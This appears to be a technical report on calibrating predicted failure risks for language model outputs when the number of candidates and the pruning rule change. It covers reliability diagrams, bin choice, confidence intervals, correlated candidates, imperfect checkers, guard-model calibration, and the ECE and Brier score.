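# Calibration of predicted failure probabilities for language model outputs, and its stability when search and pruning change

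## What a predicted failure probability refers to

A language model produces text by sampling, so the same prompt can yield a sound answer on one run and a faulty one on the next. Many systems therefore generate several answers to a prompt, estimate the probability that each is faulty, discard most of them and return one. Often, if the estimate is low enough, the system passes the answer on without further checking, and otherwise a person or a stronger model looks at it first. This only works if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the answers with an estimated 5% chance of failure do fail. Estimates that are calibrated when a system generates four answers per prompt may not be when it generates thirty-two, or when it discards answers by a different rule.

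### A pipeline and its parts

As an example, a service answers questions about medicines under the rule that no reply may state a dose above the maximum on the label. Each user question is a prompt, for which a language model writes N candidate replies, say 32. A predictor gives each candidate a predicted risk of breaking the rule, between 0 and 1. A pruning rule discards some candidates, perhaps all those with a predicted risk above 10%, and the system returns the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted risk. (Pruning here does not refer to removing weights from a network, its other meaning in machine learning.) A checker, in this case a pharmacist who consults the label, then decides whether the returned reply broke the rule.

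A best-of-N system generates N candidates and returns the one with the best score. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, ran such systems on arithmetic and reasoning problems. One model wrote up to 32 answers, or 256 in some tests, and a second model scored them.

An output is a violation if it fails a stated yes-or-no requirement, such as following a safety rule, matching a file format or giving a correct answer. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, represents this with an indicator that equals 1 if the output breaks any requirement that applies and 0 otherwise. Many papers instead report confidence that an output is correct. This report converts their figures to risk, which is one minus confidence.

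### Calibration and discrimination

Once a reply exists, it either contains an excessive dose or it doesn't. So what could a 3% risk for that one reply mean? It describes the reply as a member of a group, namely all the outputs to which the predictor gives 3%. Write V for the checker's verdict and r for the predicted risk. The predictor is calibrated if

P(V = 1 | r = ρ) = ρ

for every value ρ that it assigns. No single case can confirm or refute this, a point that Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, illustrate with rain: a dry day does not show that an 80% forecast was wrong, but a long run of such days should be wet about 80% of the time. In practice one sorts outputs with similar risks into bins and compares the averages, and a plot of the result is a reliability diagram.

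The group of outputs that a predicted failure probability refers to depends on both the predictor and the output. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that two calibrated forecasters can give tomorrow different chances of rain, such as 60% and 30%. This is possible because they group days differently. It rains on 60% of the days that the first forecaster groups with tomorrow, and on 30% of the days that the second does.

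A predictor can be calibrated and still be useless for choosing between replies. Suppose that 2% of all the candidates in the medicines service are violations, and that the predictor gives every candidate a risk of 0.02. It is perfectly calibrated, because all the candidates fall into one group and 2% of that group are violations. But it gives no reason to prefer one reply to another, and any threshold lets through either all of them or none. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) defines a predictor that does not discriminate as one whose prediction always equals the overall mean, as it does here. Calibration measures do not expose this flaw. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, on the measures known before theirs, replacing all of a predictor's numbers with their average never makes the calibration error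 worse and often makes it better.

The constant predictor lacks discrimination, which is the ability to rank violations above non-violations, whatever values it assigns. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly drawn violation has a higher predicted risk than a randomly drawn non-violation, with ties counting as half. The constant predictor's AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. A predictor can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. If it predicts 0.6 for every violation and 0.4 for every non-violation, its AUROC is 1, but the actual violation rates in those two groups are 1 and 0.

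In real systems, predicted risks can rank outputs informatively and still be far from the observed failure rates. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied a protocol in which several copies of a language model each propose an answer to an olympiad maths problem and state a confidence in it. Over 23,391 proposed answers, the stated risk averaged 21%, but 48% of the answers were wrong. The ordering was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.72. A calibration map, a function fitted on labelled outputs to convert raw scores into probabilities, cut the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.278 to 0.008 and left the AUROC at 0.72. With a different model, the AUROC was 0.54 on maths or biology questions in one setting and 0.44 in the other, and no map that preserves the order of the scores can improve either value.

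### Where the numbers come from

The predictor can be any of several things, and the choice affects what its number can do.

*Token probabilities.* A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a system can read these off directly. Zhuang and colleagues put a question to their scoring model with the possible answers labelled by letters, take the model's raw score z for each letter, and convert the scores into probabilities:

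p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The constant T is fitted on held-out data and makes the probabilities more or less extreme. If the options are "correct" and "incorrect", the probability of "incorrect" is a predicted failure probability.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence. This takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals, but the answers cluster on a few values. In the mathematics tests of *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidence gave between 15 and 22 usable thresholds, compared with 372 for a readout trained for the purpose. On code, one model gave half of its outputs its lowest stated risk, so any threshold that accepted any outputs had to accept at least half of them.

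A classifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples of violations and non-violations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the generating model's internal activations as input instead of the finished text. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tests both probes and confidence scores for picking the best candidate. A classifier's raw output may not be a probability. Silva Filho and colleagues note that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, outputs a distance from a decision boundary.

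*Learned verifiers* are models trained specifically to judge candidate answers, and most judge one candidate at a time. The verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) judges all N candidates together. With 64 candidates per problem on AMC12, an American school mathematics competition, the answers it chose were wrong 41.3% of the time, compared with 44.8% for the best competing method that scored candidates separately. But if a reply's score can depend on the other candidates, raising N may change its predicted risk even when its text stays the same.

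### Four events

"The failure risk is 3%" could be a claim about any of these:

- a given candidate is a violation
- the returned output is a violation
- at least one of the N candidates is a violation
- a partial output, if the model finishes it, will be a violation.

A candidate's failure rate depends on the prompt, the model and the sampling method. Mohandas defines it for each prompt as the probability that a newly sampled output is a violation. This probability does not depend on N, the number of replies sampled. If the model draws its replies independently and in the same way, the 32nd is no more likely to be a violation than the first.

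The returned output can violate at a different rate from the candidates because the system chooses it. With the constant predictor, the choice is arbitrary, and the returned output violates at the same rate as any candidate. With a perfect predictor, it violates only if every candidate does. If each reply to a prompt independently has a 20% chance of violating, a perfect predictor would cut the rate from 20% with one candidate to 4% with two. Real predictors usually fall somewhere between the constant and perfect predictors. A candidate's score also may not apply to what the user receives, because the system may rewrite the candidate after scoring it. In the protocol that Jiang and colleagues audited, the most confident copy of the model is selected to speak and then writes its message afresh. In 20.4% of the valid pairs, that message gave a different answer from the one that had been scored.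 Rewriting raised the error rate by 1.7 percentage points in the main setting and lowered it by between 0.9 and 12.2 points in the three others.

Whether at least one candidate violates matters when discarded candidates can still do harm. A system may show the user all 32 replies, or it may run 32 candidate programs to see which one works. For a system that returns one candidate unaltered, this rate is also a ceiling: the returned output cannot violate more often than at least one candidate does. (The floor is the rate at which all N violate.)

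A failure probability for a partial output is a prediction about the finished output. A half-written reply that has not yet named a dose breaks no rule, and whether the finished reply breaks one depends on how the model continues. The probability therefore refers to the possible continuations under a particular way of generating them. Before the first word, it is the risk for the prompt as a whole. Once the reply is complete, the only remaining uncertainty is how the text will be judged.

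### Thirty-two candidates at 2%

A calibrated probability most easily leads to a wrong answer for the third event on the list, at least one violation among N candidates. Suppose each of the 32 candidates in the medicines service has a 2% risk of a violation, independently of the others. The probability that none has a violation is 0.98^32, or about 52%, so the probability of at least one violation is about 48%.

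The same 2% average could also be distributed unevenly across prompts. The model might never state an excessive dose on 90% of prompts, but have a 20% chance of doing so in each reply to the other 10%, which might be questions about medicines whose maximum is lower for children. Because 90% of prompts would never produce a violation, however many replies the model wrote, the probability that at least one of 32 candidates states an excessive dose would be 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^32), or about 10%.

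| Candidates per prompt | 2% risk on every prompt | 20% risk on a tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 47.6% | 10.0% |
| 128 | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The general formula is 1 − E[(1 − p)^N], where p is the violation probability of a randomly drawn prompt. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the same expression for the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts. Because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, spreading the risk unevenly over prompts can only lower the result. How fast the result rises at large N depends on the prompts with very small but nonzero risk, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows for successes.

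The 48% would be correct for 32 prompts drawn at random with one reply each. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they forecast whether a model will misbehave anywhere in a large deployment. They multiply together each prompt's probability of not producing misbehavior, and find that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to produce it.

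The evidence favours the uneven column. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, twenty times each. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, failed 41.7% of single trials. If trials were independent and every task equally hard, it would have a 99.998% chance of failing a given task at least once in twenty trials. The estimate from the data is 53.1%. That estimate puts each task's observed success rate into the formula, which tends to underestimate the chance of failure slightly, but this bias is too small to explain the gap. Uneven difficulty may not be the only cause, since repeated runs can also share a prompt template or the state of a cache, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes.

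Two different predictors would both be calibrated on the uneven service. One gives every candidate a 2% failure probability, and the other gives 20% to candidates from the risky prompts and zero to the rest. Multiplying the success probabilities implied by the first predictor gives a 48% chance that at least one of a prompt's candidates fails, which is wrong. The same calculation with the second predictor, averaged over prompts, gives the correct 10%. Calibration does not show whether candidates for the same prompt tend to fail together, and the calculation depends on this.

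The second predictor has an AUROC of about 0.96, but it does not help choose a reply because all the candidates for a given prompt have the same predicted risk. The returned output violates 2% of the time at both N = 1 and N = 32. Jiang and colleagues found a milder case of this. They trained a model to predict which proposed answers were correct, and its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence, but it was no better at picking answers. Its strongest input was the discussion round, which is the same for all the answers available at that point. An AUROC pooled over prompts can therefore be high even when the predictor ranks candidates poorly within each prompt, and best-of-N uses only the within-prompt ranking.

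### Which relation has to stay stable

A search setting is a fixed combination of the number of candidates generated (N), pruning rule, sampling temperature and final selection rule. When N increases, the share of returned outputs that violate can fall, because the purpose of generating more candidates is to pick the one that looks safest. The share of prompts with at least one violating candidate can rise. Neither change is a fault in the predictor. Suppose returned outputs violate 2% of the time at N = 1 and 0.5% at N = 32. If their predicted risks fall to match, the predictions are as good as before. If the predicted risks fall to 0.1%, the predictions have become less trustworthy because they understate the risk, even though the service is safer.

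The relevant comparison is therefore of violation rates among returned outputs with the same predicted risk. Zhuang and colleagues made this comparison with their 9-billion-parameter verifier. Of the individual answers with a predicted risk between 10% and 20%, 8% were wrong, compared with 22% of the answers in the same band that the system had picked as the best of 32.

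## Sorting outputs into risk bins and counting violations

Zhuang and colleagues' violation rates of 8% and 22% are for outputs with a predicted risk between 10% and 20%. Repeating the count for every band of predicted risk gives a reliability diagram. Each rate is estimated from a limited number of outputs, so a gap between the predicted and observed rates may come from a fault in the predictor or only from chance in sampling.

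### The procedure

1. Freeze the predictor. Fix its weights, its prompt, any calibration map and the search setting, so that every predicted risk comes from the same function.
2. Score held-out outputs. These should come from prompts that played no part in training the predictor or fitting its map. A new reply to an old prompt is not enough, because the predictor may have learned how risky that prompt is.
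3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, and do this before anyone sees the checker's verdicts.
4. Have the checker label all the outputs in each bin, or a random sample of them. Compute the bin's mean predicted risk and its violation rate.
5. Attach an interval to each violation rate.
6. Plot one point per bin, with mean predicted risk on the horizontal axis and violation rate on the vertical axis.

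The points of a calibrated predictor lie close to the diagonal. If a point lies above it, the predictor understates the risk in that bin, and the signed gap (the violation rate minus the mean predicted risk) is positive.

The horizontal position of each bin's point should be the bin's mean prediction, not its centre. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, give an example in which the bin from 0 to 10% has a mean prediction of 2% and an observed rate of 8%. The gap is 6 percentage points, but a point plotted at the bin's centre, 5%, would show a gap of only 3. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) counts a score that falls exactly on an edge in the lower bin and puts an exact 0 in the first bin, which matters because some calibration maps output exactly 0 or 1. The same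 guide prints the number of items under each bin. Without those counts, two diagrams can look identical even though one is based on far fewer outputs.

The reliability diagram comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues recount that in 1920 Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by predicted probability and recorded how often it rained in each. It rained for 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. A reliability diagram is a plot of such a table, and Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, trace the continuing habit of using about ten bins to Hallenbeck's table.

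### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of predicted risk, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of outputs. The choice of bins can change whether a model appears well calibrated. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but miscalibrated for predictions between 50% and 90% with equal-width bins.

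There is no agreed number of bins either. Kängsepp and colleagues report that most studies use 10, 15 or 20. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal-width bins to test a predictor of unsafe replies on 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets. In *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) try setting the number of bins to the square root of the number of outputs. This would split 1,000 outputs into about 32 bins of 31 outputs each, so a bin with a 2% violation rate would contain, on average, fewer than one violation. Kängsepp and colleagues instead suggest cross-validation, which involves forming different numbers of bins on one part of the data and keeping the number that best predicts the labels in the rest.

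When violations are rare, most predicted risks are near zero and fall into the first equal-width bin, whose average can hide large errors. Suppose this bin holds 600 outputs with a mean predicted risk of 2%, and 18 of them (3%) are violations. The 600 might consist of 400 outputs with a predicted risk of 0.5% and 200 with a predicted risk of 5%, with a violation rate of 3% in both groups. The predictor would then understate the risk sixfold in the larger group and overstate it in the smaller one, and the errors would partly cancel. A service with an acceptance threshold of 1% would use the 400 outputs unchecked, expecting 2 violations and getting 12. Narrow bins near zero reveal such errors, and an edge placed exactly at the threshold keeps accepted and rejected outputs in separate bins.

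Equal-count bins are narrow where predictions cluster, but they can be far too broad elsewhere. Storm forecasters have the same problem, since most of their forecast probabilities are close to zero. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges neighbours until each holds roughly the same number of forecasts, but limits merged bins to 10 percentage points. This rule suits rare violations too, although narrow bins need more labelled outputs. At a violation rate of 1%, a bin needs about 1,000 outputs to contain ten violations.

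Errors can also cancel between groups of outputs that share a bin. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the diagram for all items together showed only small gaps because the gaps in different groups were in different directions. If the medicines service answers questions about both adults and children, it needs a separate diagram for each group.

### Reading a table of 1,000 outputs

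The following figures are invented. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are two standard ways to give a range of true violation rates compatible with an observed count.

| Outputs | Mean predicted risk | Violations | Violation rate | Signed gap (points) | Wilson 95% | Clopper–Pearson 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 18 | 3% | +1 | 1.9–4.7% | 1.8–4.7% |
| 250 | 10% | 35 | 14% | +4 | 10.2–18.8% | 9.9–19.0% |
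| 100 | 30% | 38 | 38% | +8 | 29.1–47.8% | 28.5–48.3% |
| 50 | 70% | 30 | 60% | −10 | 46.2–72.4% | 45.2–73.6% |

For an observed rate p̂ among n outputs, the Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. It contains every true rate from which the observed rate would lie less than 1.96 standard errors away. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the true rate at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, and is usually a little wider as a result.

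In the first bin, the predictor implied 12 violations and the checker found 18. Both intervals include the predicted 2%, so the excess could be chance. They also include 4%, so the true risk could be twice the predicted risk. If the same rates held in a bin of about 750 outputs, the gap would exceed sampling noise.

The second bin is borderline because the Wilson interval excludes the predicted 10% and the Clopper–Pearson interval includes it, each by a fraction of a percentage point. It would be unwise to draw a strong conclusion from this, since with four bins, even a perfectly calibrated predictor has about a 19% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes the predicted rate.

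The last two bins have the largest gaps in the table, 8 and 10 points, but for their size these gaps are the least informative. The bins contain only 100 and 50 outputs, so their intervals are wide enough to include the predicted 30% and 70%. A point's distance from the diagonal is therefore a poor guide to whether the predictions are miscalibrated.

The totals give stronger evidence than any single row. The predictions imply 102 violations, and the checker found 121. If the predictor were calibrated and the outputs independent, the standard deviation of the total would be about 8, so the excess of 19 is 2.3 standard deviations. The predictor probably understates risk overall, but the table can't reliably show in which bins.

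Coarser bins could have hidden the pattern. Regrouping the table into four bins of 250 outputs each, with every output assigned the mean predicted risk of its original bin, would combine outputs at 10%, 30% and 70% in the riskiest bin. That bin would have a mean predicted risk of 30% and an expected violation rate of about 33%, so it would look well calibrated.

### No violations in 300 outputs

If a low-risk bin holds 300 outputs and the checker finds no violations, the observed violation rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) gives the chance of finding no violations in M independent samples as (1 − ν)^M, where ν is the true rate. Setting this to 5% for M = 300 gives ν = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. A true rate above that would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time, so the one-sided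 95% upper confidence bound is about 1%. This bound is approximately 3/M.

Finding no violations in 300 outputs is consistent with a predicted risk of 0.1%, but it is only weak evidence for it. The chance of this result is 74% if the true rate is 0.1%, and still 22% if the true rate is 0.5%. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no violations.

### Candidates that share a prompt

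All these intervals assume independent outputs, but several candidates for the same prompt usually aren't independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats repeated generations as trials with one failure probability, but only for a fixed model, prompt and temperature. When a test pools prompts, that probability varies between them. Mohandas notes that some prompts are intrinsically high-risk because they are ambiguous, underspecified or lack context.

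In the uneven version of the medicines service, a randomly chosen reply has a 2% risk of being a violation. But if one reply to a prompt is a violation, the prompt must belong to the risky tenth, and every other reply to it has a 20% risk.

A large number of outputs can therefore hold much less information than the same number of independent ones. With m outputs per prompt and a correlation ρ between the verdicts on any two of them, the variance of the violation rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times its value for independent outputs. In the uneven service, ρ is 0.18. If a tester puts 32 replies to each of 100 prompts in one bin, the 3,200 replies give an estimate of the rate no more precise than 478 independent replies would. The 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, instead of the 0.5 expected if all the replies were independent.

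Correlation within a bin comes from differences between prompts that the predictor has missed. A predictor that gave exactly 20% to every reply from the risky prompts would leave no correlation in the 20% bin, but real predictors capture only part of the difference. If the 250 outputs in the table's second bin came from 25 prompts with ten replies each, and ρ was 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 132 independent outputs. The Wilson interval would widen to 9–21% and now include the predicted 10%.

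When a test has several candidates per prompt, the remedy is to resample whole prompts. Each round draws as many prompts as the test contains, with replacement, and keeps all of each prompt's outputs with their predicted risks and verdicts. It then recomputes each bin's signed gap with the same bin edges. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of a bin's recomputed gaps is its interval, and the bin's gap exceeds sampling noise if that interval excludes zero. Posocco and Bonnefoy similarly resample a held-out set to put a band around a whole reliability curve, a smoothed version of the diagram.

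Resampling fails for a bin without violations, since every redrawn set also has none. The 1% bound holds if the 300 outputs come from 300 separately drawn prompts. If they are 30 replies to each of ten prompts, the test may well include no risky prompt, so the uneven service, whose true rate is 2%, has a 35% chance of showing no violations. With 300 separate prompts, that chance would be 0.2%. Returned outputs are easier to handle than candidates because there is only one per prompt.

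### When the checker makes mistakes

So far, the violation rate has been the share of outputs that the checker marks as violations. The checker can be wrong, particularly if it is another language model. The checker's sensitivity is the share of true violations that it marks, and its specificity is the share of compliant outputs that it passes.

If 1% of 10,000 outputs are true violations, a checker with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity marks 90 of the 100 violations and 2% of the 9,900 compliant outputs, which is 198. More than two thirds of the marked outputs are therefore not violations. The observed violation rate is 288 in 10,000, or about 2.9%, so a perfectly calibrated predictor would appear to understate the risk almost threefold.

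For a true rate θ, the observed rate is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ and obtains the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction that dates from 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here it gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, which is 1%, as it should.

The correction can change whether a bin's predicted rate looks too low or too high. If this checker had labelled the 1,000 outputs above, the first bin's 3% would become 1.1%, and the predicted 2% would look too high. The second bin would fall from 14% to 13.6%, while the third would rise from 38% to 41% and the fourth from 60% to 66%. This checker overstates true rates below about 17% and understates higher ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same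 kind of crossover for labels from a language model.

Its main weakness is that someone has to measure the sensitivity and specificity. When violations are rare, the accuracy of the corrected rate depends mostly on getting the specificity right. If the true specificity were 97.5% and the tester assumed 98%, a true rate of 1% would come out as 1.6%. Assuming 90% sensitivity when the truth is 70% causes a smaller error, giving about 0.8%. Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 compliant outputs with labels from a more reliable source, such as the pharmacist. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling effort to narrow the final interval.

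The formula also fails unless the checker is more likely to flag a violation than a compliant output, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the denominator is 0.2, so each percentage point of sampling error in the observed rate becomes five in the estimate. The estimate from this checker is negative whenever the observed rate is below 40%.

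A checker that marks no violations still puts an upper bound on the true rate if its sensitivity is known. With a sensitivity of 20% and no marks in 300 independent outputs, that bound is about 5%, compared with 1% for a checker that catches every violation. The language-model judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) recognised roughly a fifth of the defect patterns in a transaction agent's conversations and reported no defects on one part of the data. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a checker is uninformative, which is slightly too strong when the sensitivity is known. But sensitivity is hard to establish when violations are rare, since a random audit of 100 outputs at a 1% rate would find about one violation.

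*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines the correction with resampling by group. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and measured the model's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) on 164 labelled pairs. Each of 10,000 rounds resampled the 82 papers, keeping each paper's pairs together, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect the uncertainty in both estimates, and applied the correction. The same steps work for a risk bin, with prompts in place of papers.

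That calculation assumes the same sensitivity and specificity for all 65,704 pairs. A reliability diagram sorts outputs by predicted risk, and it is doubtful that the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every bin. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that the correction goes wrong if labelling errors vary with the risk score. A predictor and a checker built from similar models may well miss the same violations. The checker's sensitivity would then be lowest in the low-risk bins, and the diagram would make those bins look safer than they are. Measuring the checker's errors separately in each bin avoids this but requires many more expert labels.

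### Diagrams for guard models

Guard models are classifiers that judge whether a prompt or a reply is unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) includes reliability diagrams for three families of guard models, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian. The scores are probabilities that a reply is safe, and converting them to risk doesn't change the size of any gap between predicted and observed rates. The Llama Guard and ShieldGemma curves are far from the diagonal and show overconfidence, while Granite Guardian starts much closer to it.

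The accompanying results on BeaverTails, a benchmark of replies labelled for harm, quantify the difference using the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the absolute gaps over bins and weights each bin by its size. The ECE was 0.26 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 0.48 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, and 0.05 for the smaller of the two Granite Guardian models. An average gap of 48 percentage points is much too large to be sampling noise in a benchmark of any reasonable size, and ShieldGemma's predicted risks were useless as probabilities in this test.

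Such a result depends on the test as well as the model. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured 13 guard models on seven datasets, including BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, the same Llama Guard model had an ECE of 0.27, close to the earlier figure, but the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an ECE of 0.21, less than half its earlier figure. The prompt given to the guard model, the selection of test items and the binning could each contribute to the difference. The dataset matters at least as much. The largest Qwen3Guard model had an ECE of 0.03 on one set of replies and 0.27 on a set of prompts from OpenAI's moderation data.

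## What calibration error measures and how its estimate misleads

ECE summarizes a reliability diagram in a single number, such as 0.48 or 0.03, which makes it easy to compare predictors, or one predictor under several search settings. But the number also depends on the sample size and the bins, and it doesn't show which predicted probabilities are off or whether they are too high or too low.

### Summaries of one table

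The ECE is an estimate of the true calibration error. Write c(r) for the true violation rate among all outputs, tested or not, to which the predictor gives risk r. The true calibration error is the average distance between the two:

E |c(r) − r|

No test reveals c(r) directly, because few of its outputs have exactly the same predicted risk. The ECE replaces c(r) with the violation rate in a bin:

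ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |v_b − r_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, v_b their violation rate and r_b their mean predicted risk. Some papers use ECE for the true calibration error as well as its estimate. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) prefer "estimated" for the first E, which distinguishes the estimate from the true value.

The invented table of 1,000 outputs had bins of 600, 250, 100 and 50, with signed gaps of +1, +4, +8 and −10 percentage points. Its main summaries are:

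- ECE: 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.9 points
- overall signed gap: 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.9 points
- maximum calibration error, the largest absolute gap in any bin: 10 points.

The overall signed gap is the overall violation rate, 12.1%, minus the overall mean predicted risk, 10.2%, so it doesn't depend on the bins. Overpredictions and underpredictions cancel, so a value near zero can mean either good calibration or large errors in both directions. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends reporting it beside the ECE. Together, the two numbers give the size of the error in each direction. In the table, underpredicted risk contributes 2.4 points and overpredicted risk 0.5, which add up to the ECE of 2.9 and differ by the signed gap of 1.9.

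Sign conventions for calibration measures vary, even within one paper. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which tests a dementia risk score, reports one measure that is positive when predicted risks are too high and another that is positive when they are too low. "Overconfident" is also ambiguous. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, call a predictor overconfident when the outcome it favours happens less often than predicted. By that definition, all four bins of the table are overconfident, including the last, where the predictor favours "violation" at 70% but 60% of outputs violate. The label therefore doesn't show whether predicted risk is too low, which service operators concerned about missed violations need to know.

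The maximum calibration error does not account for how many outputs each bin holds. In the table, it comes from the smallest bin, whose confidence interval includes the predicted rate. It would suit a service that needs accurate predictions at every risk level, but only if every bin is large.

Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Roelofs and colleagues do this because very poorly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. For the table, the root-mean-square gap is 4.0 points, while the ECE is 2.9. Calibration errors from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same formula.

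None of these summaries detects errors that cancel inside a bin. If the table's first bin contained the two groups described earlier, with predicted risks of 0.5% and 5%, its average error would be 2.3 points instead of 1. Splitting the bin in two would raise the table's ECE from 2.9 to 3.7 without any change in the predictor.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the verdict, where V is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

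Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (r_i − V_i)²

Lower is better. A violation with a predicted risk of 70% adds 0.09 to the sum, and one with a predicted risk of 2% adds 0.96. When outputs fall into groups with the same predicted risk, the score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / n)(r_b − v_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / n)(v_b − v)² + v(1 − v)

where v is the overall violation rate. The first term measures miscalibration and is the square of the root-mean-square gap. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' violation rates spread around the overall rate, so it rewards a predictor for separating risky outputs from safe ones. The last is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on how common violations are.

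If every output in the table had its bin's mean risk, the split would be

0.0847 = 0.0016 − 0.0232 + 0.1064

to within rounding. Miscalibration makes up less than 2% of the score. A calibration map that removed every gap would only lower the score to 0.0831, whereas a rival predictor with a resolution of 0.030 and a miscalibration term of 0.006 would reach 0.082. The rival has the better Brier score, although its root-mean-square gap is 7.7 points, nearly twice as large. In the other direction, a predictor that gave all 1,000 outputs a risk of 12.1% would be perfectly calibrated on this table and score 0.106, which is worse than either.

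The last term, outcome uncertainty, can distort comparisons between search settings. If a wider search lowers the violation rate from 12.1% to 1%, outcome uncertainty falls from 0.106 to 0.0099, and the Brier score will probably fall too, even if the predictions have become less accurate for their level of risk. *ITU-DESC*, whose outcomes are rare, also reports the Brier score of a predictor that always gives the average rate v, which is v(1 − v), and a scaled score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that baseline. The scaled score for the table is 0.20. Scaling removes most of the effect of rarity, but the scaled score still mixes calibration with resolution.

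The calibration error leaves out resolution altogether, and *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) reports the AUROC beside it.

### Why a perfect predictor has a positive ECE

Suppose a bin holds n outputs whose predicted risk and true violation rate are both p. The number of violations follows a binomial distribution, so the observed rate v has mean p and standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). Over repeated tests, the gap v − p averages zero, but its absolute value averages more than zero because chance deviations in either direction count as error.

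For a bin with more than a few expected violations, the gap is roughly normal. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is

2 ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ√(2/π)

and substituting σ gives

E |v − p| ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)).

At a risk of 10%, this is 2.4 points for 100 outputs and 0.8 points for 1,000. Now suppose a pruning rule discards 900 of 1,000 such outputs at random. The measured ECE will rise from about 0.8 to about 2.4 points, on average, although the predictor was perfectly calibrated before and after. In general, keeping one output in k multiplies this chance error by √k. (A pruning rule that does not discard at random also changes the mix of outputs, which can move the ECE for other reasons.)

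Correlation between outputs increases the inflation. The table's second bin has 250 outputs, so a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an expected gap of 1.5 points if they were independent. If they came from 25 prompts and carried only as much information as 132 independent outputs, the expected gap would be 2.1 points.

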